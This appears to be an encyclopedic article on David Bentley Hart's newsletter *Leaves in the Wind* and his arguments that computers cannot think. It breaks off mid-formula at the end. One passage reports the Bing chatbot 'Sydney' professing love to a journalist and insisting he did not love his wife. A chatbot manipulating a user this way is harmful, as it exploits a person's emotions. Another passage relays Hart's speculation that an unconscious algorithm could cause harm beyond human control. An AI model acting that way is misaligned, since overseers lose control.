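# David Bentley Hart's newsletter Leaves in the Wind on mind, machines and technology

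## David Bentley Hart and his newsletter

*Leaves in the Wind* is a subscription newsletter that the American philosopher and religious studies scholar David Bentley Hart has published on Substack since May 2021. The posts cover subjects ranging from the New Testament to baseball, and some concern the mind. Hart holds that matter in motion cannot produce thought or consciousness, and that therefore a computer cannot either. He had argued this in magazines and books before the newsletter began, and he did so at greatest length in *All Things Are Full of Gods* (2024), a philosophical dialogue modelled on Plato's.

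### Hart's work and his quarrel with materialism

Hart is an Eastern Orthodox Christian who has written on religion for decades, and others routinely call him a theologian. Hart (2025) wrote in a February newsletter post that he has never used the word about himself. He said he puts far more of himself into fiction, literary essays, observations on the arts and "disquisitions on baseball". Philosophy comes "on the next tier down", followed by debates on dogma and scripture. An essay in Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, once put his output at eighteen books, not including translations and Substack posts, and the count has since passed thirty.

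Most of Hart's philosophy starts from classical theism, the doctrine that God is the infinite source of all being and not one of the things that exist, even the greatest of them. Ehrett (2022), in *Shattering the Stupor of Boredom*, described the metaphysical consequences of that doctrine as a central focus of Hart's recent work. Hart also draws on Neoplatonism, the school of the third-century philosopher Plotinus, in which soul (*psyche*) depends on intellect (*nous*) and intellect depends on a single source, the One. *David Bentley Hart*, a profile by the philosophical interview broadcaster Closer To Truth, adds Dharmic texts, those of Hinduism and its sister religions, to his sources. The subtitle of his 2013 book *The Experience of God*, "Being, Consciousness, Bliss", translates a Sanskrit formula for ultimate reality. His 2024 Cambridge lectures, which became *The Light of Tabor* (2025),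 have the word "monistic" in their title, referring to the view that reality is fundamentally one.

In Neoplatonism and much of the Indian thought Hart admires, mind comes first and the physical world depends on it. Materialism reverses the order, holding that everything real, including the mind, consists of physical things and processes or is fully explained by them. Hart has attacked materialism for about two decades, often by criticizing Daniel Dennett, the American philosopher who tried to explain consciousness as the work of many unconscious mechanisms in the brain. He wrote about Dennett in the religious magazine *First Things* in 2007 and in *The New Atlantis*, a journal on technology and society, in 2017. The journal summed up his verdict as "five decades of majestic failure to explain consciousness". Hart also takes up materialism in his comic writing. In an essay for *First Things*,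 he introduces a Victorian cousin as the "only confirmed metaphysical materialist" in the family, and in *Roland in Moonlight* (2021) he has his dog argue against materialist accounts of consciousness.

Hart recently stated the position in a *New York Times* interview, *The Reason I'm Not an Atheist* (Wehner, 2026). Wehner asked what he most wanted readers to take from *All Things Are Full of Gods*. Hart first called the philosophical arguments against atheism unanswerable, then narrowed the claim in the same sentence to "at least the philosophical arguments for something beyond materialism". The difference matters because a person can reject materialism without accepting any God, let alone the Christian one. In this interview, the often-repeated line that Hart thinks the foundation of reality is "spiritual and mental" comes from Wehner's question.

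### What the newsletter contains

The title comes from Virgil. Hart's motto for the newsletter is a line from the *Aeneid* in which Aeneas begs the Sibyl, a prophetess, not to write her verses on leaves, in case the wind makes sport of them. Hart also dates many of his posts by the calendar of the French Revolution, with the plant or tool assigned to each day, so that a post from the middle of February 2025 bears the heading "Guède (Sextidi), 26 Pluviôse, CCXXXIII". (*Guède* is woad.)

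The newsletter includes full essays, often in numbered series such as "Reflections on the Resurrection". Hart collects shorter pieces in two running miscellanies. By September 2025, "Thoughts In and Out of Season" had reached its seventeenth instalment and "These Fragments Have I Shored", which takes its name from T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, had reached its third. He has also published lists of books and music and a translation from the Chinese of Tao Yuanming, and he reissues older work. According to *On the Fairy-Faith*, a post on the blog Experimental Theology, he reissued "The Secret Commonwealth", his 2009 defence of the belief in fairies. In *Thoughts on Decreation*, he recovers a critical review he had delivered at a seminary colloquium some years earlier.

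The recorded conversations have had guests as different as the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, the novelist China Miéville and the actor Rainn Wilson. Hart also releases them as a podcast. Audible (2026) lists eight episodes numbered between 27 and 35, all dated 19 May 2026. This is plainly the date of a bulk upload, since one episode is a lecture from 2024. Four of the eight feature Eugene McCarraher, a historian of capitalism at Villanova University. Two of the eight have machines in the title. One is "Magic, Media, Machines, Modernity", a conversation with McCarraher and the novelist Tara Isabella Burton. The other is "AI, Smartphones, and Consciousness", an hour-long interview with the Canadian broadcaster CBC. Hart writes that it began with smartphones and went on to philosophy of mind, information theory, "and (of course) dogs and otters".

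Hart wrote the February 2025 post on why he believes in Christ because a number of readers had "politely" pressed him to. The discussions under a post can be long, and they range across subjects as the posts do. On one comment page, a reader responds to Hart's thoughts on baseball by bringing up Heidegger and a memory of the 1969 Mets.

### How much of it concerns the mind

A copy of the front page of Hart's *Leaves in the Wind* (2025) from 26 September 2025 shows the ten latest posts, covering seven weeks. Each post has two unlabelled numbers beside it, which on Substack's usual layout are likes and then comments.

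| Date (2025) | Post | Subject, from the subtitle | Likes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Sept | These Fragments Have I Shored 3 | "Tiny essays in idleness" | 16 | 6 |
| 24 Sept | A Link | Discussion of original sin | 31 | 5 |
| 18 Sept | They Have Taken Away My Lord… | Resurrection | 142 | 92 |
| 15 Sept | Three Links | Original sin, dragons, a new book | 70 | 21 |
| 10 Sept | Thoughts In and Out of Season 17 | Language, voice, inscription, epic verse | 82 | 81 |
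| 2 Sept | Books for a Very Long Journey XVIII | Reading list | 48 | 26 |
| 31 Aug | Three Announcements | Two books and the subscription rates | 101 | 119 |
| 25 Aug | Music for a While VIII | Music | 38 | 54 |
| 17 Aug | Rainbows and the Prism of Perspective | Resurrection | 141 | 50 |
| 9 Aug | The Road to Damascus | Resurrection | 122 | 35 |

No title or subtitle from that summer mentions the mind, computers or AI, and the instalment on language and the living voice comes closest. The three posts on the resurrection drew 405 of the 791 likes, just over half, and the announcement about rates drew the most discussion. The top post was only four hours old, so its figures mean little. The table probably understates Hart's interest in machines somewhat, since a miscellany can include a paragraph on almost anything without mentioning it in the subtitle.

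Little had changed by the following spring. Reletter's *Leaves in the Wind*, an entry in a commercial directory of newsletters, appears to date from about the middle of March 2026, judging by the posts it lists. Three of the four latest posts were parts of a series on Hegel and Christian thought. The subtitle of one mentioned "the Unhappy Consciousness", Hegel's name for a self divided between its own finitude and an infinite God, which has little to do with brains. By then Hart had sent out 414 issues, or between one and two a week since the start. The newsletter ranked 207th among free publications and 45th among paid ones in Substack's culture charts. Reletter shows its subscriber figure only to customers, so the chart positions and likes are the best public signs of how many people read the newsletter.

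### What an outsider can read

All three Hegel posts were for paying subscribers. The fourth of the latest posts, an interview, was open to everyone. Readers who don't pay can see announcements, some comment pages, and the title and subtitle of every post in the archive. The recorded conversations are also available outside Substack through the podcast.

A paid essay usually shows its opening and then stops at an offer of a seven-day free trial. *Thoughts on Decreation* breaks off immediately after Hart introduces the remarks he means to present. The February 2025 post shows two long paragraphs but ends just as Hart announces "two historical anomalies" at the origins of Christianity that he hopes to understand better. His public remarks sometimes fill such gaps. He gave Wehner two reasons for finding Christianity compelling, the oddness of the first Christians' claims about Easter and the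 strangeness of Jesus in his own time, and these are very likely the same two anomalies. The previews of his posts on the mind are also limited evidence of his views, because a subtitle shows that he took up a subject and an opening paragraph shows how he framed it, but the argument is often in the paid part.

### *A Gathering of Leaves*

In August 2026 the University of Notre Dame Press published *A Gathering of Leaves: Extravagances and Ephemera*, a book that makes part of the newsletter available to non-subscribers. Hart (2026), in *An Announcement*, told his subscribers that it consists "in large part" of pieces from *Leaves in the Wind*, together with articles he had published elsewhere. He had revised and rearranged the newsletter pieces, in many cases to the point "of constituting new works". Agenda Bookshop's *Gathering of Leaves* includes "Leaves in the Wind substack" among the book's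 keywords.

It is harder to tell which chapters come from the newsletter. The distributor Ingram Academic's entry for the 338-page *A Gathering of Leaves* lists 38 chapters but gives no origin for any of them. A few are identifiable from their titles. "The Peach Blossom Spring", the translation from Tao Yuanming, appeared in the newsletter in October 2021. The chapter on the New York Yankees as "a moral abomination" began as a *New York Times* column in 2018, and Hart posted the complete text to his subscribers three years later. "On Writing English Prose" looks like a version of an essay he wrote for *The Lamp*, a Catholic magazine, in 2022.

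Two chapters directly concern minds and machines, "Nothing at the Bottom: Four Notes on AI" and "Organism and Paradigm: Six Notes on Mind and Matter". Ten of the book's 38 chapters are sets of notes like these. Their form closely resembles the newsletter's miscellanies, so Hart probably assembled them from the newsletter, but neither he nor the distributor has confirmed this for these two. He also revised heavily, so a sentence in the book is weak evidence for the wording of an earlier post.

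### Four terms in the argument

*One to Zero*, a review of Hart's *All Things Are Full of Gods* in The New Atlantis, lists neuroscience, quantum theory, functionalism and emergence (the appearance in a complex whole of properties that its parts lack) among the book's many topics. But most of what Hart writes about computers depends on four ideas from the philosophy of mind.

Intentionality is the property of a thought by which it is about something, and it has no special connection with intending to do things. A belief that it is raining is about the rain, whereas a puddle is an effect of the rain but is not about anything. Thoughts can also be about things that do not exist, as when a man waits at a stop for a bus that the company cancelled last year. Since a physical effect needs a real cause, this is one reason philosophers have found it hard to explain aboutness in terms of causes alone.

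Derived intentionality is the meaning that a sign or device has only because some mind reads or uses it that way. The word "milk" on a shopping list means milk because shoppers who know English read it that way. Spilt ink that happened to dry in the same shape would not mean anything. Hart holds that everything a computer stores or displays has only this derived kind of meaning. Dennett rejected the contrast with human thought, arguing that our thoughts get their meaning from natural selection much as artefacts get theirs from designers, so neither humans nor machines have an underived kind.

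Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. Doorstops are defined in the same way, since a wooden wedge, a brick and a fat dictionary are all doorstops as long as they hold the door. On a functionalist account, pain is whatever state results from bodily damage and causes wincing, complaint and an effort to get away. Silicon might fill that role as well as nerve cells do. Critics reply that something could fill the whole role without feeling anything.

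The computational theory of mind goes further and identifies thinking with a kind of computation, which could in principle run on a brain or a machine. A child doing long division, for example, brings down digits and subtracts by rule, and can reach the right answer without knowing what the sum is for. A pocket calculator reaches the same answer by other physical means. According to the theory, thinking consists of operations of this general sort, but far more numerous and intricate. A functionalist need not agree, since a state's role in a system might not be computational.

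The digits in that sum stand for numbers because people read them as numbers. Hart thinks the same is true of every symbol in every computation. Computation would then depend on minds that already understand something, so understanding could not consist of computation. A defender of the computational theory of mind can answer that symbols inside a brain or a robot need no reader, because their causal ties to the world and their role in guiding behaviour determine what they mean.

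## The case against machine minds before and in the 2024 book

Before he wrote *All Things Are Full of Gods*, Hart used two long book reviews and a magazine essay to work out his claim that symbols need a reader. He reuses his sentences freely, so the later texts don't independently support the earlier ones. But he responds to a different opponent or occasion in each, and his argument changes a little every time.

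### Dennett and the "user-illusion"

Hart criticized Dennett's book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* in *The Illusionist*, a 2017 review for The New Atlantis. Dennett argues that the mind is made of "uncomprehending competences", small operations that get something done without any understanding of what they do. In his account, natural selection accumulates them until some collections amount to comprehension. He calls consciousness, as it seems to the person who has it, a "user-illusion", and compares it to the icons on a computer screen, which let people use the machine without knowing anything about the code behind them.

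Hart's main objection is that an illusion has to appear to someone. A mirage fools a traveller because the traveller sees something, and a being with no consciousness could not have the illusion of being conscious. Dennett holds that people who insist they have real experiences have only the strength of their conviction as evidence. Hart answers that having any conviction, strong or weak, already proves that they have real experiences.

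That answer works only if a conviction must be conscious. A defender of Dennett can say that a conviction is a state that disposes people to say and do certain things, and that a brain can be in such a state, and be wrong about itself, without feeling anything. "Illusion" would then mean a false report that the brain keeps producing. Hart thinks this sort of reply changes the subject. His objection is decisive against anyone who admits that the illusion is an experience, but much weaker against someone who calls it a misjudgement.

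Hart also objects to what he calls the "pleonastic fallacy", the attempt to explain away a difference in kind by inserting many tiny steps. Materialists can reply that small steps do sometimes lead to new properties, since no single molecule of water is wet. But an observer can describe both wetness and molecules from outside, and Hart's point is that nobody can describe another person's experience that way.

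Hart's other complaint is that Dennett's account is circular. Dennett explains much of the higher mind by memes, Richard Dawkins's term for units of culture, such as words and tunes, that spread from brain to brain. Hart replies that words spread because people understand and adopt them, so memes presuppose the minds they are meant to explain. His general principle is that "no reality can be the emergent result of its own contingent effects". The objection is strong against the claim that thought originated in memes, but weaker against an account that starts from simpler animal capacities and adds culture later.

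Hart discusses computers only briefly in the review. He says that calling the mind a computer is no better than calling it an abacus, and he gives the name "Narcissan fallacy" to the mistake of taking the reflection of human purposes in a machine for a second mind. He had made the point before, in a passage from *The Experience of God* that Mars Hill Audio reprinted as *Materialism and the problem of mind*, where he remarked that cameras do not look at their pictures and televisions do not watch themselves. Hart admits that the comparison achieves little against Dennett. Dennett would happily agree that computers only seem to be conscious agents, because he thinks the same of people.

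### Chalmers and the simulated brain

Hart's next opponent, David Chalmers, agrees with him about a good deal. Chalmers is the Australian philosopher who named the "hard problem" of consciousness, the problem of why any brain process comes with experience. He is a naturalist but not a materialist, and thinks consciousness may be a basic feature of the world, like gravity. His book *Reality+* is about virtual worlds, and in *Précis of Reality+* he lists "are artificial minds genuine minds?" among the questions philosophers can ask about technology. Hart reviewed the book in *Reality Minus*, which The New Atlantis published online in February 2022 and in print that spring.

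Chalmers argues that a simulated brain with the same organization as a living one would be just as conscious. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons with computer chips, one at a time. Each chip does what its neuron did, so the patient behaves normally throughout and keeps saying that he is conscious. Chalmers says it seems unlikely that the patient's experience is fading during the process. If it survives the replacement of the last neuron, consciousness depends on how the parts of a brain are organized, not on what they are made of.

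Hart says the argument "presumes everything it is meant to prove". He sees no reason to expect the patient to behave normally, and thinks the likelier result is confusion, then stupor, and finally an inert lump of circuitry. Unlike wires, neurons grow, reroute themselves and depend on enzymes and on the history of a whole body. But Chalmers specifies chips that reproduce whatever the neurons contribute to behaviour, so Hart's objection amounts to saying that no chip could meet the specification. He may be right, but this is a claim about biology and engineering that someone could in principle refute by building the chip.

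His deeper objection does not depend on what engineers can build. He argues that a mind that can move from brain to chip must be something like a program, so Chalmers needs functionalism whether or not he accepts it. Hart thinks functionalists of Dennett's kind have the order backwards when they hope to get semantics, what signs mean, from syntax, the rules for arranging them. In his view, people who already mean things by their signs can extract rules from what they do and then build devices around those rules. The rules could not have come first, because there can be no rule for combining signs without signs to combine.

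Hart then says that a computer does not contain even the syntax. He compares looking for the program's meaning in the machine to mistaking paper, ink and glue for the contents of a book. He argues that what appears on the screen is a result only for the person reading it. He writes of what these results are inside the machine, "They are not even computations," and he repeated that sentence word for word the following year.

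### Narcissus and the chatbot

In *The myth of machine consciousness makes Narcissus of us all*, Hart (2023) wrote for general readers about the fallacy he had named in 2017. The essay first appeared in the online magazine Psyche on 22 May 2023 (Mind Matters, 2023). That February, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose had published a long exchange with the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Its messages gave its real name as Sydney, professed love for Roose and insisted that he did not really love his wife. Roose wrote afterwards that AI had crossed a threshold, but Hart thought the only threshold was in the flexibility of the algorithm.

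In Ovid's version of the myth, Narcissus sees his reflection in a pool, takes it for somebody else and falls hopelessly in love. Hart thinks people make the same mistake with computers, whose workings reflect human thought so well that another mind seems to be there on the far side of the screen. Then they make it worse. Having seen a mind in the machine, they turn round and take their own minds for machines. (Narcissus at least never concluded that he was made of water.)

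The comparison illustrates Hart's view but doesn't prove it, and it fits some machines better than others. Hart writes that the whole meaning of a program exists in the minds of those who write the code and those who use the software. This is easy to picture with ordinary software. But a large language model is an AI system that learns to produce language from large amounts of text, and its training sets billions of numbers that no programmer chose and nobody fully understands. The people who wrote its code therefore supply less of the meaning than Hart suggests, so his case has to rest mostly on the people who read its output.

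The essay ends by warning that people should fear the technology "not because it is becoming conscious, but because it never can". Hart argues that an algorithm might acquire so much freedom of operation that it seemed to have purposes. If it then "decided" to do harm, people could not appeal to its conscience, because without consciousness it would have none. Human beings could end up as functions in a machine they no longer control. Hart compares AI to printing, which changed the world even though books cannot think.

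A longer version, *The Pool of Narcissus*, in Das Goetheanum, connects the warning to derived intentionality. Hart sees no obvious limit to how effective or independent this borrowed purposefulness might come to look. He also says that computers do not play chess, so nobody can beat them at it. This supports his point about danger, because the human player still loses.

Hart uses more philosophy than the warning requires. A machine that pursues a harmful goal is dangerous whether or not it feels anything. Consciousness would not make it safe, since conscious people often ignore appeals to conscience.

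### The gods in the garden

Hart (2024) presented the whole case as a conversation in *All Things Are Full of Gods*, which Yale University Press published that August. Four Greek gods talk for six days in a garden outside all worlds, and a coda, "The Age of the Machine", follows. In March 2016, Hart's *Mind, Soul, World* had introduced a colloquium at Notre Dame on a book he was planning about consciousness and the soul, very probably this one. He said then that he was working toward "theistic idealism", the view that reality is at bottom mental and has its source in God.

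The first conversation, which The Lamp published as *The Irreducible*, begins with Psyche, the soul, reflecting on her hesitation before picking a rose. She weighed one desire against another, acted on a purpose, and then thought about what she had done in words and in logical order. She concludes that physical causes cannot account for any of this, that "no machine ever has been, or ever will be, conscious", and that nobody will ever download a mind into a computer. Hermes and her husband, Eros, agree with her. Hephaistos, the lame blacksmith who makes things for the other gods, is the materialist. He calls her conclusions "extravagant" for a story about a flower.

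Psyche offers him a bargain. She will argue against materialism and he may object as he likes. If she does reasonably well, he must then let her argue that mind is the ground of reality and that God is the source of every finite mind.

The character Psyche's views here are close to Hart's own. She says that consciousness is first-person "all the way down". Hart had used almost the same words in *The absurdity of mind as machine*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, which the blogger Ian Wardell (2023) quoted on 16 May 2023.

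### The steps of the argument

The book's fourth day, "Machine and Soul", is the one on which the gods debate computationalism and functionalism, according to a review in Seen & Unseen. Hart had already set out the steps about computers in *Reality Minus* and the Narcissus essay. Together with Psyche's opening speeches, they come to this:

1. Conscious experience, and the aboutness of thoughts, do not appear in any purely physical description of the world.
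2. Signs, and the rules for combining them, have meaning only because minds use them.
3. A computer therefore contains physical changes that people have matched to signs, and the meaning stays with the people.
4. Minds think because they want truth as such. No particular answer satisfies that desire, and so a mind can always revise the rules it has been following.
5. Computation only follows rules that minds have devised. So thought is not computation, and no quantity of computation will add up to thought.

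Psyche defends the claim about consciousness at length. She says science describes things from the outside and deliberately leaves out the first-person view, so it cannot explain the one thing that consists of a first-person view. Hephaistos replies that it is rash to say what future science will not do. She answers that the obstacle is logical, so more data will not remove it. He does better when he asks whether matter might have hidden properties that are already subjective, so that the inner and the outer are two sides of one physical thing. Psyche admits that the difference between objective and subjective does not, by itself, rule this out. She says she has other reasons to think that physical events cannot produce mental ones, adding the qualification "understood mechanistically, at least".

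Her admission matters for machines because, if matter has a hidden inner side, the silicon in a chip has one too. Chalmers accepts that physical description leaves out experience, yet he expects simulated brains to be conscious. The argument from consciousness therefore cannot by itself rule out thinking machines.

Psyche also puts language on her list of things that no mechanism explains. Hephaistos tells her to add whatever she likes, because he will still answer that what looks irreducible today is often just what nobody has explained yet. He also describes an organism as a piece of "chemical technology" that natural selection put together without a designer, which suggests a more specific reply. If he is right, selection might also have produced signals that work without anybody to interpret them. For example, a honeybee's dance sends other bees toward nectar without any bee needing a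 theory of signs.

In *The Illusionist*, Hart grants that useful associations of this sort could evolve, but he denies that they are meanings. Real signs, he says, can be separated from what they refer to and recombined in new contexts, and they depend on concepts from the start. The dispute is over whether the bee's dance has any meaning at all, since even a little would give a materialist a place to start.

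Hart's claim about the desire for truth is the least supported of his claims in these texts. In *Reality Minus* he names predecessors as different as the Indian philosopher Śaṅkara and the French Catholic Maurice Blondel, then says that for now he will "simply assert" that recognizing and judging anything depend on an appetite for the absolute. Hephaistos, who dismisses talk of God as a cover for missing explanations, could reply that curiosity kept animals alive and that, like hunger, it can keep returning without having an infinite object.

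Hart also concludes from this desire that minds can make discoveries for which no algorithm could have prepared them. If this is a prediction about what programs can produce, any program that discovers something new could refute it. Hart can avoid that refutation because he attributes whatever flexibility an algorithm has to the human desire for truth that produced it and interprets its results. But this defense relies again on the claim that everything in a computer is borrowed from minds, the second and third steps in the list. His argument depends mostly on that claim.

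### Adding 2 and 3

A pocket calculator is a good test case. When someone presses 2, plus and 3, the keys set rows of switches to high or low voltages. Engineers usually read high as 1 and low as 0, so in binary a simple adding circuit holds 010 (two) and 011 (three). It adds the columns from right to left. In the right column, a low and a high give a high. In the middle column, two highs give a low and carry a high to the next column. The result is high, low, high, or 101 (five), and the screen lights up bars in the shape of a 5.

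No number appears anywhere in the physics. Suppose that another engineer reads high as 0 and low as 1:

| | Voltages | Reading high as 1 | Reading high as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | low, high, low | 010 = 2 | 101 = 5 |
| Second number | low, high, high | 011 = 3 | 100 = 4 |
| Result | high, low, high | 101 = 5 | 010 = 2 |

The second engineer reads the circuit as following a different rule: add the two numbers, add one more, and subtract eight if the total is eight or more. On this reading, it has not added 2 and 3. A three-digit circuit that discards any final carry will follow that rule for every pair of numbers, just as reliably as it adds on the usual reading, and the voltages are the same either way. The sum exists only for a reader in the sense that the physics determines which switches are high, but somebody has to decide what sum they represent.

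A functionalist can concede most of this about the calculator, which is not connected to anything that comes in fives. But the same circuit could be part of a robot that lays tables. When the robot's camera detects two guests in one room and three in another, the circuit goes to high, low, high, and the arm puts out five plates. Anyone who reads that state as two will wrongly expect two plates. The robot's connections with guests and plates therefore favour reading the state as five, even if nobody looks at the switches. Functionalists hold that brain states get their meaning in the same way.

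Hart could reply that people built the robot to lay tables, and that people decide whether five plates is the right number. The robot has no stake in whether a guest goes without a plate. But an animal that miscounts its predators does have a stake, and nobody designed it to count. The functionalist will say that the animal's inner states can therefore be right or wrong whether or not anyone observes them. Hart would call this another useful association. The calculator example therefore supports his view of devices that only shuffle symbols for a user, but it does not show that meaning must be borrowed in every possible machine.

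William Rapaport argues in *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind* that computationalists should claim only that cognition is computable, not that human cognition is computation. This gives functionalists another reply to Hart. People might think by some other means, while a program achieved the same result by computing. Hart could then be right that thought is not computation without ruling out a thinking machine. To rule one out, he would also have to show that whatever the program produced was only a reflection of thought.

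### Why a brain and not a chip

Even if Hart is right about the calculator, a difficulty remains. He accepts that a nerve impulse has no more meaning in itself than a voltage does, and Psyche says that the brain does not produce the mind, although the mind may operate "through or as the brain". But if minds can work through brains that do not produce them, a reader may wonder why they could never work through machines.

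He answers that a brain belongs to a living body. In *Reality Minus* he describes machines as collections of inert parts arranged by somebody outside for a purpose, whereas an organism grows as a whole and has its own purposes. He suspects that life and mind may be the same thing. Mark Vernon, in *All Things Are Full Of Gods by David Bentley Hart*, quotes Hart as saying that mind, life and language all require "downward causation", in which the higher reality shapes the parts below it. Psyche goes further and calls life a kind of intelligence that pervades all things.

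When Eros asks Hephaistos whether he is a living being or a machine, he replies, "Why make that distinction?" He thinks he is both, a large machine composed of countless little ones. Hart can fairly say that every mind anyone has met belonged to an organism, and that is a reason to doubt claims that computers are conscious. It doesn't show that conscious computers are impossible, since every flyer was an animal until people built aircraft. Psyche's "ever will be" requires the stronger claim that life is more than chemistry and that nothing people assemble could come to share in it.

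## What the newsletter says about mind, language and machines

In the newsletter, Hart extends his argument about the mind to biology, morality and everyday technology. His most substantial known post on the subject is a November 2025 essay on entropy and morals, and the only detailed public account of its argument is by a hostile critic. Most of the other evidence consists of notes in which Hart introduces a recorded conversation and lists its topics. These lists show the topics that interested him but seldom his conclusions. He does not set out an argument about large language models in any of these notes, so the Narcissus essay and the chapter of notes on AI in *A Gathering of Leaves* are better guides to his view of chatbots.

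### Conversations before the book

In September 2022 Hart told the actor Rainn Wilson about an experience on Mount Athos, a peninsula of monasteries in northern Greece. He had been in spiritual despair, and an encounter that he could not describe convinced him that reality has a spiritual side. In the book, Psyche instead appeals to things that any reader can check, such as what it is like to make up one's mind. The experience may give Hart a good reason to reject materialism, but nobody else can examine it, and a materialist can attribute it to an unusual state of the brain.

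An early podcast episode, *A Conversation Between Eugene McCarraher, PhD., and David Bentley Hart*, touched on transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome the limits of human biology through technology. Hart lists it alongside capitalism, Romanticism and "enchantment and disenchantment", but does not record what he or McCarraher said about it. He apologizes for a voice made hoarse by smoke from Canadian wildfires, which suggests the episode dates from the summer of 2023, soon after the Narcissus essay. Some transhumanists hope to copy their minds into computers, and Psyche tells the other gods that nobody ever will.

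That autumn, in the discussion under a post about Christian doctrine, a reader asked Hart whether a spirit could exist without a body, suggesting that minds need bodies to communicate and to have histories. Hart replied that Jews, Christians and pagans in late antiquity all thought that only God was beyond having a body, and he called the bodiless angels of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas a late aberration. Because he answered with history, he did not quite commit himself on whether a bodiless spirit is possible. Still, the reply suggests that he does not think of a mind as something that could exist anywhere. If every finite mind has some kind of body, the dispute about computers is over which kinds of body can have a mind.

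In *A Conversation Between Philip Ball, PhD., and David Bentley Hart*, Hart discusses living bodies with the science writer Philip Ball, whose *How Life Works* had recently come out. The conversation probably took place in late 2023 or early 2024, before Hart's own book came out. Hart mentions "cognitive systems in organisms", a possible change of paradigm in the life sciences, and xenobots, tiny moving clusters of frog cells that American researchers first made in 2020. A computer program tested body shapes in simulation, and a microsurgeon shaped skin and heart cells to match the best designs. In a later version, the skin cells gathered into a ball by themselves and grew the hairs they used to swim.

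Xenobots are hard to place in Hart's division between assembled machines and living organisms. The later ones organized themselves in ways that nobody programmed, which fits his view that living things are more than mechanisms. But people designed and assembled the earlier ones, and if one of these ever became aware, it would refute the claim that nothing people assemble could have a mind. Hart could reply that the cells were already alive. He would then be objecting to lifeless parts rather than to manufacture itself, and would have to leave open the possibility of an artificial mind made of living tissue. He mentions xenobots only as a topic in his notes, which do not show whether he and Ball discussed this problem.

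### Entropy and the desire for the good

Hart published the November 2025 essay on the 14th. Olds (2025), in *The Ladder Tearing*, calls it "Entropy and the Metaphysics of Morals", although the post's address has "order" before "entropy", so the full title is probably a little longer. Douglas Blake Olds is a Protestant blogger with a theology of his own, and he answered Hart within three days. By his account, Hart argues that:

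1. Physics alone cannot explain consciousness, culture or moral purpose.
2. Secular theories of emergence cannot explain them either.
3. The desire for the good is not reducible to physical conditions, and it presupposes a "horizon of goodness".
4. Soul presupposes intellect, and intellect presupposes the One.

Olds agrees with Hart's attack on materialism but rejects his Neoplatonism. He has little reason to credit an opponent with good arguments he didn't make, so his report of the first two points is probably sound. His account of Hart's remedy is less reliable. He says that Hart wants to recover an older metaphysics in which beauty draws creatures toward God, but the long passages he quotes come from Hart's *The Beauty of the Infinite* (2003), and he quotes no full sentence from the essay. Near the end, the article also refers to Olds as "you", so some of the summary may not be his own.

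In physics, entropy measures how many arrangements of a system's smallest parts would look the same from outside. A hot cup of coffee and the cold room around it have less entropy together than they do after reaching the same temperature, because the heat can then be spread among the molecules in more ways. Total entropy tends to rise, though a plant or animal can stay highly ordered by taking in energy and giving off heat.

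Olds names music among the things that Hart refuses to reduce to entropy. The mathematician Claude Shannon applied a similar formula to messages, and a short tune shows what this measure omits. The first eight notes of Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" are E, E, F, G, G, F, E, D in the key of C. Based on how often each note occurs, their entropy is about 1.9 bits per note. Playing them backwards produces a different tune with the same entropy, because each note still occurs just as often.

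A materialist can accept this, since the order of the notes is also a physical fact, and any recording preserves it. The example refutes only someone who thinks that entropy is a complete description of music. Hart needs the further claim that even a complete physical description would omit something, most plausibly the listener's experience of the music, so his argument about music depends on his argument about consciousness.

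Hart's claim about desire is a moral version of his earlier claim about truth. Suppose a woman gives up a holiday to nurse a sick friend. She judges one good to be better than another, and since she would have enjoyed the holiday more, her standard cannot simply be her own enjoyment. According to Olds, Hart thinks that such a desire points to goodness itself. An opponent can answer that comparisons do not require a perfect example, because a carpenter can see that one plank is longer than another without believing in a longest possible plank. This reply is good but incomplete, because the carpenter can lay the planks side by side, and nobody has a similar way to compare a holiday with caring for a friend. The woman's standard still needs an explanation, though it need not be God.

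The last step comes from Plotinus, who holds that soul thinks in sequence, as a student works through a proof line by line. To see that the proof holds, the student has to grasp the lines together, and Plotinus attributes the perfect form of that grasp to intellect, which knows all truths at once. But intellect still involves a thinker and the many things it thinks about. Plotinus holds that whatever has parts owes its unity to something simpler, so he traces intellect to the One, which has no parts. A materialist will object to the step from soul to intellect, arguing that a brain can check a proof with memory and attention and needs no universal intellect behind it.

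Hart had written about Plotinus well before this, including in a 2019 review of a translation of the *Enneads*. Psyche's bargain with Hephaistos in the book also follows much the same order. The Neoplatonic part of the essay therefore restates the book in more traditional vocabulary, and the discussions of entropy and moral purpose are more likely to be additions.

### The essay beside the rose

The book begins with a brief exchange about a flower rather than with culture or morals. In the scene, which The Lamp printed, three gods are listening to the birds when Psyche walks in with a red rose and asks Eros, "Do you see this flower, my love?" He does. She says she has just plucked it in the courtyard, and he says he had guessed so. In those few lines the characters have seen, remembered and inferred something, and the reader accepts all this as ordinary before anyone mentions materialism.

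By Olds's account, the essay relies more on things that people share, such as music and moral life. Hart therefore can't be accused of resting everything on private feelings, since a physicist and a historian can both study the same cathedral. But materialists can also respond more easily to this kind of argument, because psychology, economics and evolutionary biology already explain a good deal about culture from the outside. These fields have much less to offer on first-person experience, which is where Psyche starts.

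Another advantage of the dialogue is Hephaistos, who interrupts and sometimes wins a point. Olds mentions no such opponent in the essay. In a newsletter, Hart can take up a single theme and reach his conclusion without five hundred pages of preparation, but readers who want a materialist's reply may have to supply it themselves.

The ladder in Olds's title is also simpler than the picture in the book. Olds mostly describes an ascent from physics through soul and intellect to the One. In a sentence that Vernon quotes from the book, Hart says of mind, life and language that causation from above "informs their 'upward' evolution in particular beings". On that view, an explanation of nature starts with mind, even if minds appear late in nature's history. Hart can therefore accept that animals evolved while denying that unthinking matter alone explains how they did.

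### Love and natural selection

Hart returned to morality in June 2026 with *Two Links* (Hart, 2026), which recommends his interview on the programme *Solomon and Smith*. He says the interview concerned "the presence of love within the structure of reality". He dates the post only as 11 Messidor, which must be about 29 June, since *Telling the Tale* (Hart, 2025) dates an earlier post as both 25 Prairial and 13 June.

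The description of the interview comes from the programme's hosts. According to them, Hart discussed Nietzsche, Darwin and the limits of evolutionary psychology, and explained why he thinks reductive accounts of morality fail. The hosts also list *The Selfish Gene*, in which Richard Dawkins popularized an explanation of altruism that the biologist William Hamilton had worked out in the 1960s. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread if

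*r × b > c*

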